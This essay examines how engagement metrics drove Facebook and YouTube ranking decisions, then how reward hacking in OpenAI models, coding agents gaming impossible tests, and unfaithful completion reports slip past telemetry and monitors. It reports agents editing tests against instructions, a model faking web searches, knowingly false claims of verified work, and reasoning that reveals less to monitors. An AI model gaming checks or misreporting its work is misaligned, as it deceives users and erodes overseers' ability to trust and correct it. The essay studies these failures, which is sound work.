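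A leaked plan for a similar test, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed slowing down fast-moving reshares, demoting posts from deep in a reshare chain and removing downstream MSI from all content, to find out which best reduced inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. The team planned to judge the results partly on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A company has good reason to measure how a fix affects growth, but the plan doesn't specify how much growth would be worth giving up to prevent violence.

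Facebook went further in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

In 2019 a data scientist found that the feed's scores for posts had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored up to a billion. Facebook usually penalised a bad post by halving its score, so a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top. The penalties were least effective on the posts that the models predicted would be most engaging.

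### The "bad for the world" experiment

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports the clearest case of Facebook choosing a weaker fix to protect a metric. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Cunningham and colleagues add that this was especially true of the top 1–2% of posts by reach.

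The team used the answers to train a classifier that predicted which posts users would call bad, and then demoted those posts in the feed. In early tests this reduced the visibility of objectionable content. It also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. An internal summary of the experiment describes the results as good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

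In a second experiment, the team demoted more posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first version, but sessions and time spent didn't fall. Facebook approved this version.

Bing adopted sessions per user as a measure because people stop returning to a search engine that fails them. But at Facebook, sessions per user fell when the feed contained fewer posts that users judged harmful. People use a search engine to complete a task, but they may return to a feed to see how an argument is going, even if they would call the argument bad for the world.

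Facebook's choice is partly defensible, because the weaker version was still better than no demotion and the stronger one would have buried some harmless posts that the classifier got wrong. The loss of those posts may explain some of the fall in sessions. A company spokesman also said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But the summary lists the fall in sessions as the only problem with the stronger version, and Roose and colleagues don't mention any attempt to run it for longer to see whether people came back.

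*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that Facebook's teams routinely tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it lowered engagement too much, even if it was meant to catch posts that broke the rules. Engineers also received alerts when likes or comments fell, and investigated, but the article doesn't mention a similar alert for a rise in anger.

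Facebook could act quickly under outside pressure. Days after the November 2020 US election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, and executives replied that they had always meant it to be temporary.

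Roose and colleagues report that Facebook's policy executives vetoed a tool for telling users that they had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this and said that the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped.

### Facebook's two-year and one-year experiments

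Facebook has run a few experiments long enough to see whether users come back. In one, it gave a randomly chosen group a feed with fewer quality rules. The rules that made the most difference were those against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements). After one month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users.

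After one month, the quality rules seemed to be a sacrifice Facebook was making to be responsible, but after two years they seemed to be good for its business. Cunningham and colleagues took the later result from a book by Horwitz, and they don't report how large the drop was. The experiment still has an advantage over most evidence of this kind, because Facebook assigned people at random and waited much longer than the usual two weeks.

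The notifications experiment took a year to show a gain. *Notifications* (Analytics at Meta, 2023) explains that the team suspected more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, so it continued the experiment despite the early loss. Usage gradually recovered as people began opening the app on their own.

The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), a summary of Wall Street Journal data, reports that Facebook and nearly every other major social app were sending more notifications in January 2024 than in July 2023. The additional notifications weren't necessarily less relevant, but the increase went against the lesson Meta's analysts had drawn from the finding.

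### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to get clicks, which a misleading title or thumbnail can attract as easily as a good video. That year it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that more users kept returning in the long run.

Watch time penalises a video that people abandon after ten seconds, but not one that holds them for an hour with a false story. The Bloomberg article *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bergen, 2019) reported that employees had raised concerns about such videos for years while the company pursued a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. YouTube turned down a suggestion from Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer who left in 2016, to keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending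 them.

In January 2019 YouTube similarly announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as ones promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat, without deleting them. By the end of the year it reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure depends on YouTube's own definition of borderline and leaves out viewing by subscribers, who may be the people most attached to this material.

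YouTube had more direct evidence that demoting low-quality videos could eventually increase viewing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the company ranked tabloid-style videos, which it called "trashy", lower in its recommendations. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a holdout group.

The company now also asks viewers what they thought of a video and trains a model to predict the answers of viewers it doesn't survey. People give nearly everything four or five stars out of five, so one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between.

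### Which repairs paid for themselves

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group by three months |
| Facebook removes some quality rules | Posts seen up about 0.4% at one month | Less activity after two years |
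| Facebook stops counting angry reactions | No change in activity | Not reported |
| Facebook strongly demotes "bad for the world" posts | Fewer sessions | Unknown, because Facebook released a weaker version |

An employee in one of Facebook's training videos said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The first three rows support this. Clickbait, trashy videos and pointless notifications disappoint the people who click on them, and after enough disappointments they use the product less.

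Unlike clickbait, a false rumour may leave the person who enjoys it and passes it on content, while harming whoever acts on it or becomes its target. If so, a company that waits a year will see a benefit from removing clickbait, but may see none from removing popular falsehoods. This would explain why Facebook kept some repairs and weakened others, but nobody outside the company can check it, because there is no public long-run result for the stronger "bad for the world" demotion, which might also have benefited the company.

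Former employees describe a general reluctance to put growth at risk to improve safety. Their testimony appears in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta, Facebook's parent company, and other platforms. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, head of safety and well-being at Instagram until 2023, testified that it was generally difficult to make safety changes that might noticeably affect growth or daily users. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which testimony to quote, and Meta says the case relies on cherry-picked quotations.

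### Project Mercury

All the figures so far describe people who are using the product. To find out whether they would be better off without it, Meta designed Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019, an experiment in which randomly chosen people would be asked to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month.

According to the school districts' brief, people in the pilot tests who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project on the grounds that negative media coverage of the company had biased the answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked internally whether the coverage could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

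Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025) reports Meta's fuller explanation that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

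This is a real weakness of any such experiment, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report feeling better. But Meta could have run a better study by asking people about their expectations beforehand and checking whether those who expected no benefit also improved.

A larger experiment has since found an effect in the same direction. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

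An effect of 0.060 standard deviations is small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average may hide larger effects in some groups. Exploratory analysis suggests that leaving Facebook mainly benefited people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly benefited women under 25. As in Project Mercury, participants' expectations may have influenced the results. Facebook's usage figures counted each person who left as a lost user, even though those who left felt slightly better on average.

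The brief also describes internal research on "problematic use", which Meta's researchers defined as very frequent guilt or loss of control over using Facebook, combined with harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. In a 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, they put its prevalence at 12.5%. They associated it with frequent checking and more total time on Facebook, which also raise the engagement metrics of sessions and time spent. In December 2020 a senior data scientist wrote, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". The survey can't show that Facebook caused these problems, because people who sleep badly may also check their phones more.

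Documents unsealed in October 2026 suggest that Meta also rejected other internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Similar evidence featured in the cases that Meta lost in 2026.

### Experiments that found no effect

Outside studies provide much weaker evidence that feeds change what people believe. Academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. They removed reshares for some, showed others less from like-minded sources and gave others a chronological feed. According to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes detectably affected political polarisation.

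AdNews' *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) describes an experiment that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months among more than 15,000 users. The experiment produced no measurable change in belief in false claims, trust in the media or polarisation, even among the users who had previously seen the most misinformation.

Turning off a feed's ranking doesn't necessarily reduce the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues report that this share rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when the feed was chronological, probably because the normal ranking includes quality rules as well as predicted engagement. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

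These results count against the strongest claims about Facebook, such as the claim that its ranking is the main cause of political division. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before social media. But the experiments can't test the complaint that publishers and parties made in 2018. They changed what a small group of people read, while everyone who posts kept writing for the ordinary feed. If a Polish party turns negative because the ranking rewards it, its posts reach both groups in the experiment, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect.

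Timing is another limitation of the 2020 studies. Facebook gave more weight to publisher quality just after the election, so the ordinary feed may have been cleaner than usual while the researchers compared it with their altered versions. Polarisation is also only one kind of harm. A feed that spreads fake cures or threats can hurt people without changing how they feel about the other party.

The evidence on YouTube is similar. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked the browsing of more than a thousand American adults. It found that recommendations rarely led ordinary viewers down the "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos that critics had feared. Most viewing of extremist channels was by a small group of people who already held resentful views, and who often reached the channels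 through subscriptions or links from other sites.

The data are from 2020, after YouTube had reduced borderline recommendations. The result is equally consistent with the rabbit hole always having been a myth and with YouTube having largely fixed it. It does suggest that, whatever watch time YouTube gave up in 2019, its recommendations afterwards seldom led new viewers to extremist channels.

### Changing the feed from outside

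Researchers can also test a fix without a platform's cooperation by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that alters what they see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used such an extension to hide rude or hateful text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from some of 742 users for six weeks. Those users spent 9.2% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there, and their own posts were less toxic.

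A second experiment with 4,120 people helps explain why engagement fell. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. But people also seemed to want more money to read further posts like the hateful one, which suggests they disliked the experience even as they clicked. Posts that merely contained swearing had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than similar posts without swearing.

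Six weeks is short compared with Facebook's own experiments, and the extension removed posts without adding better ones. Stray and colleagues ran a longer test that also added content. From September 2024 to February 2025, they gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) or one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

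On average, the alternative feeds reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by 1.5 points. The researchers estimate that this reverses about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the US. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

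The effect on time spent depended on the platform:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.37 minutes less |
| Reddit | 0.20 minutes less |
| X | 0.32 minutes more |

Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between the good of society and the good of the business. On X, people with a less divisive feed used the site more. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the changes in total use could differ.

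Users of the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly those who got the added news or the posts that challenged stereotypes. The feed that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in users' experience. It appeared to reduce time on Facebook and increase time on X, so X could justify releasing it on usage figures alone, while Facebook would have to accept a small loss in usage.

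## Two faults that mis-set rewards put into OpenAI's models

Facebook could ask users which posts they thought were bad for the world, but asking doesn't help when users can't see the fault. Users couldn't see that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The model also began putting goblins into its metaphors, a fault users could see. In both cases, training had rewarded something OpenAI didn't mean to encourage.

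No public evidence shows that either fault raised ratings, return visits or any other deployment metric, so neither is a confirmed case of misbehaviour that metrics register as success. But the first, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, resembles such cases in being hard to correct, because users have little reason to complain about it.

### Searches that weren't searches

ChatGPT's reasoning models can look things up with a browser tool. If a user asks what a loan would cost per month at today's interest rates, a model with this fault might use the browser only to do the arithmetic, then answer as if it had looked up the rates. The user would think the answer came from a search and trust it too much.

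OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 had learned to invoke search superficially. A reward for using the web tool would teach this if the model earned it regardless of what it used the tool for. Telemetry that only counted browser calls would also have recorded each call as a search, but there is no sign that OpenAI judged the model by such a count.

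OpenAI compared the rates of several kinds of misaligned behaviour, which goes against what developers or users intend, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the next model, GPT-5.2, was deceptive 1.6% of the time overall, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI got these figures by running AI monitors over conversations from pre-release A/B tests. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering.

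The two percentages cover every kind of deception, including invented citations and overconfident answers, so they don't show how much of the fall came from less calculator hacking. In a separate test, OpenAI asked questions that needed the web and made every browser call return an error. GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 9.1% of these cases and GPT-5.1 in 9.4%, so whatever OpenAI fixed did little to make the model admit that a search had failed.

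### Goblins from the "Nerdy" personality

"Nerdy" was one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge when using it, and trained the model to adopt it with a separate reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this signal unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

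After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't look especially alarming, and OpenAI traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and mentioned goblins even more often.

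The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward signal tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

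A third of goblin mentions came from personalities other than Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as training examples. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

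OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

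OpenAI took about four months to find the cause of a fault that anyone could see. Each goblin was harmless, and some people found them charming, so there was little urgency. Once OpenAI investigated, it could count a distinctive word across millions of answers, but it can't count false searches this way because the answers look normal.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To find hidden faults before release, OpenAI has developed a kind of production evaluation (a test built from real use) called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

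1. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes a new answer in place of the old model's.
3. A reviewing model searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, and a grading model counts how often each kind occurs.
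5. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

Models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them, which is one reason to use real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

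The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and about 1.3 million conversations. Williams and colleagues found that the review of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have exposed calculator hacking before release. OpenAI already knew about the fault when they ran this analysis, so the finding is weaker evidence than a discovery made in advance.

Outsiders may be able to do something similar. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often as it had in real use. But forecasts based on WildChat were poor in general for tool-related and other agent-like faults. Their errors for six such categories, including calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

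### How well the forecasts held up

The main test was GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour the day after its launch was announced. They revised the forecasts in April after improving the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The table shows five of the 20.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
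|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast of the 20 was a steep fall in calculator hacking. The rate instead tripled to about one answer in 2,800, or 21 times the forecast. The simulation also missed a large rise in answers that encourage emotional reliance. That error is worrying for a company that tracks return visits, since people who depend on a chatbot may well come back more often.

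OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included calculator hacking in an earlier version of the forecast, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". It concluded that the release was unlikely to cause very significant increases in misbehaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking is still rare and probably isn't among the most dangerous faults, but it was the hidden fault that OpenAI already knew about and was trying to measure.

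Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI reports that the typical one was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so it might predict 15 cases where there were 10. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods, one of which was OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe answers from any of the models. This comparison covered only banned content, such as hate and sexual material, and did not include deception.

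The other method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, this meant copying GPT-5.2's figures, and the simulation beat it on 11 of the 20 behaviours but did no better on average. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that were more stable. However, copying old figures can't predict an increase, and warning of increases is the main reason to forecast before release.

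### The trouble with simulated tools

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation or from chance. They found that the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating answers and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since addressed.

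Tools are a more lasting problem because a web search may return different results a month later, and a coding agent changes files as it works. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

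OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 42% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge was also a newer model, so the imitation may have become less convincing, or the judge may have become better at spotting it.

OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's use in ChatGPT. That is encouraging, but the earlier simulation had also shown very little calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. OpenAI had meanwhile changed its methods so much that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, the model in between.

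### What the reviewing model can miss

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It may also miss more common faults if the reviewing model doesn't recognise them.

Williams and colleagues reviewed about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They conclude from this that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in their sample. The conclusion assumes that the reviewer notices any new fault that appears at least ten times. Their direct evidence for this assumption is one fairly common fault, calculator hacking.

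OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test, using a monitor that rates the severity of coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI took real cases, removed the relevant type of fault from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. Of the cases originally rated 3, the monitor still gave 95% a score of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3. Staff mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably never have seen most of these. OpenAI says it is developing further checks to bring unusual cases with low ratings to people's attention.

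The reviewers also depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Part of that drop could come from less revealing reasoning, although OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better in tests of its actions.

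The review of GPT-5.4's conversations didn't report the goblins either, although the model had mentioned them more often than its predecessors since its launch. That was reasonable, because the review was meant to find misaligned behaviour, and using the word in a metaphor doesn't deceive anyone. The pattern is visible only when someone counts the word across many answers.

Sycophancy could go undetected in a similar way. It is not one of the 20 behaviours on the list, and the closest are reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance. If a model calmly agreed with a user's bad business plan, all 20 counts could stay the same, and the reviewing model would have to identify the agreement as a fault without help from the list.

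## Coding agents whose gamed tasks are counted as done

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a project's files, runs commands and tests the result, often with nobody watching. Agent products mostly record signs that the work is finished, and all of those signs can be present when it isn't. This problem is easy to miss because software either works or it doesn't, which makes task completion look like a much safer metric than whether users liked an answer.

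### One task through the telemetry

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an online shop from charging customers twice when they double-click the "Pay" button. The table follows this task through a simplified product.

| Step | What the telemetry records | Usual interpretation | How a false success gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer makes the request | A new task | The request describes what the developer wants | It leaves out something the developer takes for granted, such as payments by phone |
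| Agent edits the code | Files and lines changed | The work is progressing | The agent edits a page that customers don't use |
| Tests pass | A successful test run | The bug is gone | No test clicks the button twice, or the agent has weakened the one that did |
| Agent reports completion | A task marked "done" | The agent finished and checked its work | The agent never ran the final version |
| Developer accepts | A click of approval | The developer checked the change | The developer read only the agent's summary |
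| Change stays in the project | Code still there a month later | The change works | Nobody has connected the customers' complaints to this change |

Each sign of success depends on the one before it, so together they are not independent confirmations. The agent reports completion because the tests passed, the developer accepts the code because of the report, and the code stays because the developer accepted it. One gap in the tests can therefore lead to a success being recorded at every step. As with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, the log shows that the agent used a tool but not what the tool achieved.

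*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The agent combined the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The developer discovered the mistake only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

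A coding agent can make a mistake, or it can game the task, which is a form of reward hacking. The telemetry looks the same in both cases, so measuring gaming requires a special kind of test.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that an agent can pass only by gaming them. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (real issues from open-source projects), and had an AI model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong, so a test might require 5 where the instructions require 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

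The instructions told agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. An agent that follows them should therefore score zero. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also ran the original human solution against the altered tests and threw out any task where that solution still passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents changed the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that passed the tests but didn't do what the instructions asked.

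Small changes to the setup made a large difference:

| Change to the setup | Tasks | GPT-5's gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | From 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | Conflicting SWE-bench | From 66% to 54% |
| An option to hand the task to a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | From 54% to 9% |

The last result suggests that much of the gaming happened because the agent had no accepted way to stop. The option to stop reduced gaming much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests from agents nearly eliminated successful gaming, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

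If a company tracks completion rates, letting a coding agent hand back tasks would lower that metric even if every customer were better off. The company would count each returned task as unfinished, whereas it would have counted a gamed one as done.

A change that improves an agent's benchmark score can also increase gaming. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several attempts and told them which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and gaming on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Someone who looked only at the unaltered tasks would have seen the gain and kept the change.

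These rates don't measure how often agents game real work. Most real tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that can find it has less reason to cheat. But real projects do contain outdated and mistaken tests, and some tasks are beyond the agent's ability. The study's models also date from 2025. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model's final score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

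### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

An agent can also pass tests without gaming them and still leave the task unfinished. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It couldn't see the tests, and the researchers checked that it hadn't gamed them. It passed 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, mostly on missing tests, documentation and formatting. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work was still useful.

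The reviewers in that study worked for METR, and it had only four passing results. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects covered by SWE-bench. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. The set also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

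Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. Only the second group are clearly false successes for a customer who wants working software. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and its result isn't an estimate of how much accepted work in live products is bad.

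Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks and found that some tests could do this because a developer had written them to confirm one particular change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests, but a small check found an exception in one of 27 issues. A company can't correct its pass rate by subtracting a fixed percentage, because tests can accept bad solutions as well as reject good ones, at rates that depend on the tests.

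### Reports that overstate the work

The agent's final report matters more as developers hand over longer tasks, because it may be all they read. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected. About 69% of these overstated the agent's success. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it would start normally. The user tried it immediately and it hung. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version.

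The 37% is not a failure rate, because some of the false claims were minor, such as a miscounted to-do list, and a report can contain an error even when the main task succeeded. The sessions also came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and these developers may not be typical. Still, the evidence comes from real use rather than from tasks designed to expose misbehaviour.

OpenAI observed false completion claims in about 0.26% of GPT-5.4's answers in ChatGPT. This isn't directly comparable with the much higher rate from Yang and colleagues, who counted any unsupported claim in a long report, because most ChatGPT answers don't report on completed work.

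OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misreport completion in ChatGPT about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. During internal coding work, however, OpenAI's monitor caught Sol changing a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. The model's reasoning showed that this statement was knowingly false. When the user challenged it, Sol found that the script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's work, particularly on long tasks.

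OpenAI usually rates overclaimed success as low in severity, which is reasonable compared with deleting someone's data. But if staff still read mainly the most severe cases, as they did with GPT-5.5, they will see few in which an agent falsely claimed to have finished.

*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared each final report with the record of the work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success. A company that scores agents by completed tasks therefore rewards the less reliable kind of report.

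Running a coding agent on the same task again may not expose a wrong answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks. One model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. Wrong answers were often confident and consistent across runs, so a developer who compared two runs could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

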